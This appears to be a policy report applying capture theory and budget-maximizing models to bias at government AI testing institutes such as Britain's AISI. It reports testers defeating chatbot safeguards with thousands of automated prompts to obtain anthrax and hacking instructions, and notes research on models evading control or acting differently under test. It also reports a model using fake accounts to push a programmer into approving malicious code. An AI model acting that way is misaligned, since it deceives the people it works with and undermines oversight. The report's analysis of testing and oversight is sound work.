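# Capture or budget-seeking: what public choice theory predicts about bias in government AI institutes

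## Government AI testing bodies and what bias would mean for them

Since 2023 several governments have set up small expert bodies that test advanced AI models and advise on their risks. "Institute" here means a body of this kind that has no power to license, fine or forbid. An institute cannot order developers, the companies that build the models, to change anything, so its influence depends on what it reports and on whether ministers, companies and the public believe it. A bias toward alarm or reassurance could weaken that trust, and the institute has no legal orders to fall back on. Public choice, the economics of political behavior, offers two theories of why a public body's work might be biased, and they predict opposite errors for an AI institute.

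### The British and American institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the British institute to the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 with about £100 million. The government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, when it hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In early 2025 a new government renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), the new name came with a broader mandate that added AI-enabled cyberattacks and other hostile uses to the original work on safety. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its website, it has £66 million a year in funding, more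 than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for research grants.

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in the same month as Britain and placed it in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Since autumn 2026 its official name has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but this report uses "CAISI", which remains more familiar. CAISI is much smaller than Britain's AISI. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff in 2024, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget.

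Neither institute has regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues treat this as a defining trait of the early institutes and see advantages in it, because the institutes could stay small and quick and kept out of the political fights that come with regulating an important industry. ABC News draws a comparison with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. An AI institute can test a model and publish the results if the developer provides access, but it cannot set binding standards.

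Developers hand over unreleased models voluntarily. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies expect stronger enforcement if they refuse, and developers also benefit by learning about weaknesses they can then fix. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave AISI access to Mythos, a model it had kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. No other government body outside the United States received access, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

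Five months later the arrangement looked less secure. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It then emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. An American official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gave the reason as "because they're American companies". Access returned after 17 days, but *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) concludes that the institute can no longer take it for granted, since it relies on goodwill and only legislation could change that. The reversal allows developers to share their models with AISI (The Straits Times, 2026, *US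 reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*), but does not require them to.

### How a test runs

Testing begins when a developer gives institute staff access to a model, ideally before its release. It is less clear how much else the staff get to see. The AI Security Institute mentions privileged access to developers' approaches, while The Star reports that the institute's researchers receive no information about how companies train and create the leading models. Testers therefore have to learn about a model mostly by observing what it does.

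Next, staff choose a danger and turn it into tasks. AISI's research areas include help with cyberattacks, the strength of safeguards, models' ability to copy themselves or evade control, and influence on people's views. Some tasks measure ability, such as AISI's 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Others measure safeguards, the refusals and filters that should keep a user from getting dangerous help. AISI gives away its testing software, Inspect, and several other national institutes use it, so a choice built into the software can affect their tests too.

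Testers then try to draw out what the model can do, which specialists call elicitation. A model's score depends on the instructions it receives, the software tools it can use and the number of attempts the testers allow. In May 2026, AISI staff showed a reporter how much these conditions matter. They asked a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually listed materials and equipment with step-by-step instructions. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot.

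If the model produces the instructions in such a test, the testers know that its safeguards can fail, but if it still refuses after an hour, they know only that an hour of that method was not enough. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a possibility that AISI studies, so even a thorough test could give misleading results.

After the testing, staff write up their findings. A minister cannot tell from a table of scores whether a model is dangerous, so somebody has to decide what level of performance is worrying and put that judgment into words. AISI shares the weaknesses it finds with the developer, whose engineers try to fix them and report back.

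The last decision is what to publish. AISI released its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, but it shares a lot of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Some of this secrecy is easy to defend, since a full account of how to get an anthrax recipe from a model would help anyone who wanted one. CAISI also published test reports but stopped in 2026.

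### What counts as bias

Bias here means a systematic gap between what an institute reports and what its evidence supports. Let *E* be the level of risk supported by all the institute's evidence, including unpublished results, and let *R* be the level a sensible reader would infer from its reports. *R* may differ from *E* in any one report. If the differences roughly cancel out over many reports, the institute is making honest errors. If they don't, it has an alarm bias when *R* is above *E* on average and a reassurance bias when *R* is below. Neither quantity can be measured directly, but the notation helps distinguish bias from honest error.

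Suppose a model completes a simulated attack on an undefended network in three out of ten attempts. A report that the model "can take over corporate networks unaided" would overstate this result, and a report that it "poses no practical threat" would understate it. Either could be a hurried drafter's mistake. Only the same kind of mistake, repeated in the same direction across many reports, would show bias.

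An institute can also faithfully report evidence that is wrong. Suppose a software fault cuts the model off halfway through each attempt, nobody notices, and the institute publishes the resulting low score with a fair account of its method. The true risk is then higher than *E*, but *R* still equals *E*. The institute has made a mistake, possibly a serious one, but it is not biased in the sense used here.

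A finding can be alarming without being biased. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star. If the testers did get past every model's safeguards, and the reports describe how they did it, *R* and *E* are both high and there is no gap between them, even though a suspicious reader might conclude that the institute needs a threat. There is also no gap when a calm report describes a harmless model, because both are low. The tone of an institute's reports is therefore poor evidence of bias until someone has compared it with the underlying results.

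### Where bias can enter

There are five places in a test where bias can enter, and at none of them does anyone have to write a false sentence.

An institute's choice of what to test can introduce bias. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. An institute that tested only for hacking would learn nothing about biological weapons or manipulation, and people could mistake a good result for evidence that the model was safe overall. The bias could equally run the other way if staff looked only where they expected to find something frightening. Hacking tests support claims only about hacking, so a report is misleading if what it says or leaves out suggests a verdict on the whole model. Critics cited by Araujo and colleagues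 make a related complaint that the early institutes' tests cover unfairness and discrimination too thinly.

The effort testers put into drawing out abilities matters at least as much. If the AISI team had stopped at the chatbot's first refusal, it could have reported that the model withholds instructions for making anthrax. After thousands of prompts, it found that the model would provide them. A tester who gives up early and writes "safe" claims more than a short attempt can support, which is reassurance bias if it happens regularly. Alarm bias would look like a report that says the model gave the recipe but leaves out how much effort that took, so that readers think anyone could get it on the first try.

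Testing bodies use thresholds to decide whether a score means that a model is capable. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model finishes all 32 steps of the network attack in two runs out of ten. It counts as capable if the rule requires one success, but not if the rule requires success in half of the runs. Either rule is defensible, because an attacker who can try again may need only one success, while a tool that usually fails is less useful to an amateur. This leaves room for bias if staff choose or change the rule after seeing the scores.

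A report's wording can be biased even when everyone agrees on the numbers. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which stay on the developer's computers. It found that two recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them, and that the gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A drafter could accurately write either that open models are catching up with the best closed ones or that they still trail by months. The institute printed both ranges in its summary, so readers can check the wording against the figures.

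Of the five choices, what to publish is the hardest for an outsider to examine. AISI published its Mythos results within a week but has kept many other results private. Outsiders cannot tell whether the private results are milder or worse than the published ones, so they cannot tell whether the public record overstates or understates the danger. The same problem affects methods. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the White House had still not released its August testing framework in September 2026, so outsiders could not check what testers are told to look for.

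### Public choice and its two predictions

Public choice applies the methods of economics to politics. It assumes that officials respond to incentives as other people do. They may care a great deal about the public interest, but they also care about their careers, reputations and working conditions. James Buchanan, a founder of the field, called it "politics without romance".

Staff at a testing body will take more care to avoid mistakes that bring them trouble than mistakes that don't. A team that dreads embarrassing a developer may rerun a test after a frightening score but accept a comforting one at once. A team that needs to hold a minister's attention may do the reverse. Each decision may be reasonable on its own, and everyone involved can believe they are only checking their work, but most of the errors left uncorrected will be in the same direction. A body's incentives can therefore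 bias its results in a predictable direction even if nobody lies.

Public choice theory predicts a tendency toward bias, and the prediction can fail. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock warned in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that a theory of this kind explains only some undetermined fraction of what people do collectively. Professional pride, or the knowledge that other testers will examine the same model, may outweigh the incentive to bias results.

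The two main theories differ on which incentive is stronger for an institute. Capture theory predicts reassurance bias, because the institute depends on developers for access to models and will tend to favor their interests in its work. The budget-maximizing model predicts alarm bias, because the institute's sponsor, the legislature or ministry that grants its budget, will pay more for protection against a threat that looks larger.

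## Capture theory applied to a body with no legal powers

A public body is captured when its work favors the interests of the industry it oversees over the public interest. Economists developed capture theory to explain agencies that can license firms and set prices, so it may not apply to an AI institute with no legal powers. That depends on which steps of the original argument require such powers.

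### Stigler's argument

The economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland found no evidence that regulating electricity companies lowered prices for consumers. As Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues recount in *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), Stigler then asked why regulation that failed at its stated purpose existed, and why it lasted. He answered in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries want regulation.

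Capture theory starts from the state's power to coerce. A government can tax firms and households and direct what they do without their consent, which no private company may do. An industry that gains the use of this power can earn profits that competition would otherwise eliminate.

The next premise is that a rule's gains can go to a few firms while its losses are spread across many consumers. Suppose ten firms would each gain $100 million a year from a rule that costs each of 200 million consumers $10. Consumers lose $2 billion in total and the firms gain $1 billion, but no consumer will spend much time fighting over $10, while every firm has good reason to hire lobbyists. Stigler argued that elections do little to correct this because voters choose representatives only occasionally, and on all issues at once. A consumer cannot vote on the rule separately and has little reason to find out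 that it exists.

Ten firms can also organize more easily than millions of consumers. Everyone who would benefit from a campaign has a reason to let others pay for it, and this is harder to overcome in a large group. Stigler admitted that economists had no satisfactory theory of group behavior, but he thought it plausible that a more concentrated industry could devote more resources to campaigning. Political parties need votes and money, and an organized industry can offer both. A legislator who turns down ten large industries can expect all ten to back a more cooperative successor. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit, though he allowed for exceptions such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards.

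Stigler listed four benefits that an industry may seek from the state:

- Subsidy is the most obvious. US domestic airlines received $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies through 1968, some of it for carrying no mail. The drawback is that cash attracts new firms, which then want a share.
- Control of entry avoids that problem. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.
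- Action on substitutes and complements changes the market for products that customers use instead of the industry's own or together with it. Butter producers would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread.
- Price-fixing by a public body stops firms from undercutting one another. One example was the ban on paying interest on demand deposits, which spared banks from competing for them.

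To test the theory, Stigler looked at trucks. In the early 1930s railroads were losing short-haul freight to them, and every state limited how much a truck could weigh. He fitted this equation to data from the 48 states:

weight limit = *a* + *b* × (farm trucks) + *c* × (rail haul) + *d* × (good roads)

"Farm trucks" is the number of trucks on farms per 1,000 agricultural workers, "rail haul" is the average length of a rail freight journey in miles, and "good roads" is the percentage of state highways with a high-quality surface. Stigler expected higher weight limits where any of the three was larger, because farmers wanted heavy trucks, railroads had less to fear from trucks on long journeys, and good roads could bear more weight.

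For four-wheel trucks, all three variables had the expected effect and were statistically significant, and together they explained about half of the variation in limits between states. An extra 100 miles of average rail haul was associated with a weight limit about 2,900 pounds higher. The equation for six-wheel trucks explained only about a quarter of the variation, and its *t*-value for road quality was 1.15, below the roughly 2 that researchers usually look for. Stigler's text nevertheless calls all three variables significant. His most direct evidence of railroad influence came from Texas and Louisiana, which limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

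The statistical result also has an innocent explanation, because a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that freight travels farther by rail in thinly populated states, where a heavy truck also endangers fewer people.

### What later work changed

Sam Peltzman put Stigler's theory into mathematical form in 1976 and corrected it. As Carrigan and Coglianese describe his version, politicians and regulators seek support from consumers as well as from the industry, and choose whatever brings the most support overall. When a regulator sets a price, for example, each increase wins support from producers and loses some from consumers, so the regulator stops when the next increase would lose as much support as it gained. The industry does better than it would under competition,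 but it doesn't get everything it wants.

An institute faces a similar choice when it words a report. Softening a finding may please the developer, but it may also weaken the institute's standing with ministers, security agencies and other scientists. Peltzman's correction therefore suggests a limited reassurance bias. An institute under industry influence would soften its findings but would rarely call a plainly dangerous model safe.

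Peltzman later made another correction, in Lancieri and colleagues, by separating the creation of a regulatory body from its operation. Industries often resist new regulation, as they did with US labor reforms in the 1930s and social regulation in the 1970s, but once the body exists they usually play a prominent part in what it does. It therefore matters little for capture that governments, not developers, set up the AI institutes, because developers can gain influence afterward.

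Carrigan and Coglianese also argue that Stigler's boldest sentences exaggerate the power of business, which often fights costly rules and loses. Within a decade of his article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking, both favorite examples of industries that used the state to keep competitors out. Carrigan and Coglianese add that he made little distinction between legislators and officials, who face different incentives. This is a serious gap if we apply his theory to an institute, because its staff don't run for office and have no use for campaign contributions. Developers would have to influence them some other way. Finally, Carrigan and Coglianese say the theory leaves out motives such as belief in an agency's mission.

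### Strong, weak, corrosive and cultural capture

Critics often call an agency captured when they simply dislike its decisions, so the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss proposed a stricter definition. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes it from the introduction to their book on the subject. Under this definition, regulation is captured when it consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the industry's, through the industry's own "intent and action". A single lenient decision isn't enough, and neither is a pattern of leniency that the industry did nothing to bring about.

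Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, let *B* be the benefits of a regulation, *K* its costs and *C* the losses due to capture. The regulation is worth having, before capture, if

*B* − *K* ≥ *η*

where *η* is the least net benefit that would justify it. Capture is strong if it reverses the verdict, so that

*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*

and weak if the regulation still clears the bar. The dividing line is *C* = *B* − *K* − *η*. With invented figures of 100 for *B*, 30 for *K* and 10 for *η*, capture is weak as long as it destroys less than 60. At 20 the regulation is worse than it should be but still worth keeping. At 65 the public would be better off without it.

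The same arithmetic works for an institute if *B* is the value of its findings to the people who use them. *K* is small, so an institute could lose much of its value to capture and still be worth its budget. But if a minister drops a precaution because of the institute's false reassurance, *C* may be larger than *B*, in which case the country would have been safer with no institute.

Moss and Carpenter also distinguish kinds of capture by their purpose. In the cases that interested Stigler, firms wanted regulation because it kept competitors out. In corrosive capture, firms want less regulation, and the captured agency weakens its rules or their enforcement. Moss and Carpenter think this form is probably now more common. Reassurance bias at an institute would resemble corrosive capture, since a soft report weakens the case for oversight.

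In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's view of the world and sincerely believe that what is good for the industry is good for the public. Wallach summarizes three routes identified by James Kwak, a legal scholar who developed the idea: officials may identify with the people they oversee, defer to their status, or want to avoid conflict with people they meet face to face. Because none of these requires a bribe or even a request, cultural capture is plausible in a small technical field and hard to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, described the difficulty of distinguishing it from "plain old ideology". An AISI tester who thinks a developer's safeguards are good may have absorbed the developer's outlook, or may have reached that conclusion by examining the safeguards.

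Moss and Carpenter conclude that most regulatory systems probably suffer some weak capture, but credible evidence of strong or pervasive capture is hard to find. When contributors to their edited volume went back to the records, the evidence for capture in several famous cases looked weaker. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which later writers took as a favor to existing stations. Moss and a co-author found no evidence that broadcasters had exerted improper influence, and listeners and manufacturers also supported the decision. According to Wallach, Moss and Carpenter doubt that any case meets their own definition of capture without controversy.

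Carpenter has also shown how an honest regulator can look captured. In an essay in Lancieri and colleagues, he imagines a regulator that updates its beliefs rationally. It has more data on older, larger firms, so it is less uncertain about them and approves their products more readily. These firms benefit even though nobody has influenced the regulator. He reports that this model fits how the US Food and Drug Administration behaves far better than Stigler's does. Similarly, an institute that has tested five generations of one company's models could have good grounds for writing more confidently about the sixth than about a newcomer's first. A series of reassuring reports about familiar developers would therefore be weak evidence of capture.

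### What a developer could want from an institute

An institute cannot supply most of what the industries in Stigler's theory wanted from government. It cannot close a market to new companies or fix the price of a chatbot subscription, and it has no large subsidies to give to developers. If capture theory applies, a developer must want something that an advisory body can supply.

An institute with no legal powers could still give a developer something valuable, such as a clean test result that people believe. The developer could show it to customers who worry about safety, or to a court after an accident. The result might become more valuable if it also protected the developer from lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes such protection for developers that choose to be certified by private bodies, which government would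 authorize and oversee. Certified developers would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and the protection would cover harm that users cause by misusing their models. An institute cannot grant that protection, but a legislature could attach it to the institute's tests, and a clean result would then be worth whatever the lawsuits would have cost.

But a clean result is useful to a developer only while people trust the institute, and a developer that pushed for obviously soft reports would destroy that trust. This is a further reason to expect any reassurance bias to be modest and to occur where outsiders have trouble seeing it, such as in how long testers keep trying to get past a model's safeguards.

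Developers may also want to delay binding law. Araujo and colleagues report a concern that the voluntary relationship between institutes and companies may reduce the appetite for effective regulation. A minister under pressure to legislate can answer that experts already test the most advanced models, and a reassuring report makes that answer more convincing. The developer may benefit even if every report is accurate, because the existence of the testing program can be enough to support the minister's answer. Developers who want delay therefore have a motive to influence an institute, but slow legislation doesn't prove that any of them did.

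Developers could also gain by influencing standards, which Araujo and colleagues describe as one of the institutes' core functions. This work ranges from light-touch efforts on shared procedures in Japan and the United States to the standards of the European Union's AI Office, which has broader powers and whose standards feed into regulation. A developer would prefer a standard built around tests it already runs. A large developer may even welcome a standard that is expensive to meet. According to the blog Conversable Economist, Peltzman observed that large firms can much more easily bear the high fixed costs of proving a new drug safe or complying with the US banking rules of 2010, and that many smaller banks left the market. A voluntary AI standard would have a weaker effect, at least until a government or a big customer required it.

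Developers can also capture an institute by influencing its standards, in ways that a search for biased reports would miss. Suppose they persuade an institute to leave manipulation out of its standard tests, and the institute openly says that it didn't test for it. The evidence it holds, *E*, contains nothing about manipulation, and neither does the impression its reports give, *R*. Because the two match, there is no reassurance bias by the definition used here, even though the developers got what they wanted.

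### Why capture can also predict alarm

Finally, a developer could want the institute to warn people about a competitor's product. This is Stigler's third benefit, action on substitutes, and the one that depends least on legal powers. Butter producers would have liked a ban on margarine, but a government laboratory's finding that margarine was bad for the heart would also have helped them.

For a company that sells access to a closed model, the substitutes include foreign models and open-weight ones. Open models are capable enough to compete, since AISI found recent ones only months behind closed models. An institute cannot forbid anyone to use these substitutes, but its warnings may persuade a bank's security department to avoid them or a ministry to exclude them from its purchases. A legislature could go further and ban them. The coercion in Stigler's first premise is still present, but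 others exercise it on the institute's advice.

Capture theory therefore predicts that *R* is below *E* for the models of partner developers, those that give the institute access before release. For models that compete with the partners' models, *R* may be above *E*. The usual summary, that capture leads to reassurance, applies only to the partners' models.

Bias is harder to detect when opposite errors cancel out. Suppose an institute understates the risk of each partner's model by two points on a hypothetical ten-point scale and overstates the risk of each outsider's model by two. If it publishes equal numbers of reports on the two groups, its average error is zero and it looks unbiased. Anyone testing for capture therefore has to compute the average error for each group separately, which makes the published tests of outsiders' models, such as the Chinese ones, especially useful.

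The partners also compete with one another, and each might welcome a harsh report on its rivals. But an institute that needs access from all of them has reason to be lenient with all of them. It risks much less by criticizing an open-weight model, because it can download the next version without the developer's cooperation. A partner that releases its own open models would have reasons both to welcome and to oppose such criticism, so the prediction of harsher treatment is clearest for open models from developers with no relationship to the institute.

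If an institute reports that a foreign model helps with cyberattacks, legislators may also ask whether domestic models do the same. Partner developers would therefore gain more from warnings about features their own products lack, such as downloadable weights or a foreign owner, than from warnings about abilities that all advanced models share. Exaggerating only the risks of features the partners' products lack would fit capture better than exaggerating the risks of AI in general, which would expose the partners to regulation as well.

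### Bootleggers and Baptists

This can happen without an institute's staff taking orders from developers. The economist Bruce Yandle explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which he published while executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. The title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they had no legal competition on those days.

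Yandle argues more precisely in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) that lasting social regulation evolves when both kinds of group demand it. The Baptists supply a public reason that politicians can repeat, and the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits to get the measure passed. The two groups don't need to meet or even like each other. Yandle presents the theory as a footnote to Stigler and Peltzman that explains how arguments about the public interest can serve private ones.

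His example of the northern spotted owl shows how large the private gain can be. In the early 1990s, court decisions and new rules to protect the owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to logging. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose so much that it earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year before. Weyerhaeuser also employed wildlife biologists to search for owl habitat outside its own timberland.

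For open-weight AI models, the Baptists would be researchers and security officials who fear that criminals will misuse the models, and the bootleggers would be companies that sell closed ones. The Baptists have a reasonable case. Ball notes that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power, although he judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk. An institute's alarming report about an open model could be accurate and useful to the public as well as profitable for a closed developer, so the profit alone doesn't show that the report is biased.

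Yandle suggests looking at the details, since bootleggers care about those more than about the principle. They wanted a ban on selling alcohol on Sunday and would have opposed a ban on drinking it. The 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required new coal-fired power plants to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal. That made little sense as a way to reduce pollution, but it protected mines in the East that produced high-sulfur coal. The equivalent for an institute would be a test or recommendation that is stricter for open or foreign models than the danger requires. If testers spend a week attacking an open model's safeguards and an afternoon on a partner's, then compare the results as though the effort had been equal, the comparison favors the partner, whatever the testers intended.

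Exaggerating the danger of open models benefits closed developers, but under Carpenter and Moss's definition it is capture only if the industry caused the distortion through its own intent and action. If staff exaggerate only because they are worried, the benefit to closed developers is accidental. It is capture if those developers encouraged the exaggeration, for example by suggesting which rival models to test. The published reports would look the same in both cases, so evidence of capture would have to include something about how the institute chose its tests.

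### Is there enough to capture?

One objection to applying capture theory here is that a body without powers is hardly worth capturing. Araujo and colleagues come close to this objection when they suggest that institutes are better placed to work with companies because other agencies keep the strongest responsibilities, such as regulation. By Stigler's reasoning, an industry invests in influence only when the return justifies the cost, and the return should be low if an institute cannot shut out competitors or raise prices.

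An institute with no legal powers isn't worth capturing if nobody listens to it. If officials do listen, the value of influencing a report is roughly the change it makes in the chance of an official decision, multiplied by what that decision is worth to the developer. Suppose a proposed law would cost a developer $500 million, and a reassuring report would make it two percentage points less likely to pass. The report is then worth $10 million to that company, as much as CAISI's whole annual allocation. The law's cost and the change in probability are invented, but they show that influencing an institute without legal powers can be worth paying for, even if its report has only a small effect on a large decision.

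The events of 2026 give the reply limited support. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, which showed that a developer could release a leading model without a British test. If clean results were very valuable, skipping one should have put the company at a disadvantage. But the White House had asked for US agencies to test new models first, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would have chosen for itself. The request also counts against the view that the tests are unimportant, since the American government cared enough about them to insist on going first.

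Developers have been willing to hand over unreleased models at other times, but that doesn't settle the question either, because even an institute with no influence on policy could offer them free testing.

The reply also leaves out the effort that influence takes, which may be as small as the return. Stigler's industries had to win over a legislature and then defend the result against rival industries and angry voters. A developer that wants a softer report has to sway only a few dozen specialists, perhaps on a single test, and few outsiders could notice. The developer also already has leverage over those specialists, because they need its permission to see the model before the public does.

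## How developers can influence the body that tests them

Developers can offer an institute or its staff early access to models, technical knowledge, jobs and research funding, but not votes or campaign money. An institute could hardly work without access and knowledge, so accepting them is no sign of capture. But a developer can use any of the four to encourage a softer report, and some work better than others.

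### Access

Voluntary testing is what game theorists call a repeated game, in which the same players meet many times and can respond to what the others did before. A developer decides whether to show the institute its new model, and the institute tests it and decides how plainly to report the results. A few months later, both sides face the same decisions about the next model, and the developer may refuse early access if the last report was harsh.

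Suppose staff have found a serious weakness and are tempted to play it down. Let *A* be the value to them of seeing the next model early, and *d* the weight they give to the next model compared with this one, a number between 0 and 1. Let *p* be the amount by which a harsh report raises the chance that the developer withholds the next model. Playing the weakness down has a cost *s*, in lost credibility and professional pride. Staff who weigh only these things will soften the report if

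*p* × *d* × *A* > *s*

With invented values of 10 for *A*, 0.9 for *d* and 4 for *s*, the expected loss of access is 2.7 when *p* is 0.3. That is less than *s*, so honesty is the better choice. When *p* is 0.5, the expected loss rises to 4.5 and softening is better. The developer doesn't have to threaten anyone, as long as staff believe it would react.

Whether they should believe it depends on the developer's own costs. Withholding the next model cannot undo a harsh report, and the developer gives up whatever it would have gained from the test. Refusal makes sense only as an investment in softer reports on later models. Let *V* be the value of a test to the developer, *Q* the cost of the public and political reaction to a refusal, and *H* the value of a softer report on each later model. If a single refusal is enough to change the institute's behavior for good, and the developer discounts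 future models by the same *d*, refusal pays when

*H* × *d*² / (1 − *d*) > *d* × *V* + *Q*

The left side adds up the gains from the second model onward, because the institute doesn't see the first and so writes no early report on it. If *H* is 1, *V* is 5 and *d* is 0.9, the gains are 8.1 and the loss from the missed test is 4.5, so the threat is credible unless the developer loses more than 3.6 from the reaction. If *d* is 0.5, the gains shrink to 0.5 and the loss to 2.5. Carrying out the threat would then leave the developer worse off, so staff could safely ignore it.

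The threat is therefore most credible from a developer that releases models often, learns little from the tests and can refuse without much fuss. A partial refusal is the easiest to hide. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. A developer could hand over its next model on time but withhold the tools, or allow three days of testing instead of the usual ten. Outsiders would probably never hear of it, so *Q* would be close to zero. But a partial refusal also works poorly as a punishment if the institute can't tell whether the developer meant it or was just busy that week.

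Developers seem to value the tests. Oliver Ilott, a former director of AISI, told a standards summit that companies submitted their models because they wanted to hear about problems, according to the regulatory news service MLex. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release. A company that wanted only a clean certificate would have little reason to help testers break its safeguards. But a company that wants tough private testing may still want a mild public report, and *V* would then not protect against pressure on the wording.

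The value of a British test could also fall. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits, and a developer that can get the same bugs found elsewhere loses less by refusing AISI. A threat to refuse testing should be weaker against CAISI, because the US government has other ways to hurt an American company. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, required Anthropic to get licenses before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not separate foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on July 1, according to the University of Surrey. Such a decision could make developers hesitate to refuse CAISI even if CAISI had no part in it.

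Developers have refused access several times, but the known refusals don't look much like punishment. Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised AISI early access. Six months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide it for their latest models. AISI was then too new to have criticised them much, so they were more likely reluctant to give access than retaliating.

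The refusals of September 2026 had a different cause. Mythos 5.1 launched on September 1 for approved partners only (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. OpenAI still let AISI test its Astra model at about the same time, according to Jones. The White House's request to let American agencies go first covered the new models that both companies launched three weeks later (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). In July, Constantin (2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*) had already described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models.

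If Washington decides who sees a model, Britain's AISI gains less by writing a gentle report. In the formula, *p* includes only refusals caused by the harsh report itself, and a White House policy that applies to every new model would have the same effect whether the report was kind or harsh. The events of September showed how easily AISI could lose access, but they therefore gave its staff little reason to go easy on Anthropic.

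AISI's conduct in October also counts against the idea that it was afraid to offend. During an AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real programmer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This very embarrassing result became public within weeks of Anthropic's refusal. But it is weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, and newer models had already behaved better. The company therefore had less to lose than it would have had from the same finding about its latest product.

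The reaction to a refusal, *Q*, is harder to judge. After Anthropic bypassed AISI, the Cabinet Office responded mildly, saying only that the institute continued to work closely with industry partners, "including Anthropic" (Jones). But *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten critical gaps in British AI policy. If refusals help to bring about such laws, they harm developers far more than bad publicity would.

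### A power to compel access

In July 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group, called for a dedicated regulator with legal powers to compel developers to provide models for testing, set conditions for their public release and intervene when it found harm. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarizes the group's argument that AISI has world-class technical ability but relies on voluntary cooperation and has no link to regulatory action, so Britain can identify a risk without being able to prevent it.

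Compelled access would take away most of the developer's leverage. If a developer could not legally withhold its next model, *p* would fall toward zero, and testing staff would have no reason to soften a report for the sake of access. The law could also prevent some partial refusals. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute wanted compelled access to cover training data and documentation as well as the model, because testers could usually only send prompts through the developer's ordinary API. But no law can make engineers helpful, and a developer could hand over everything required without mentioning odd behavior that its own staff had noticed.

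Enforcement is a bigger problem. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that most of the leading models come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed making access a condition of operating in the UK, a market of nearly 70 million people. A developer that objected could still threaten to leave the country. That would be a larger threat, but a much less credible one, because the developer would lose its British customers as well as a free test.

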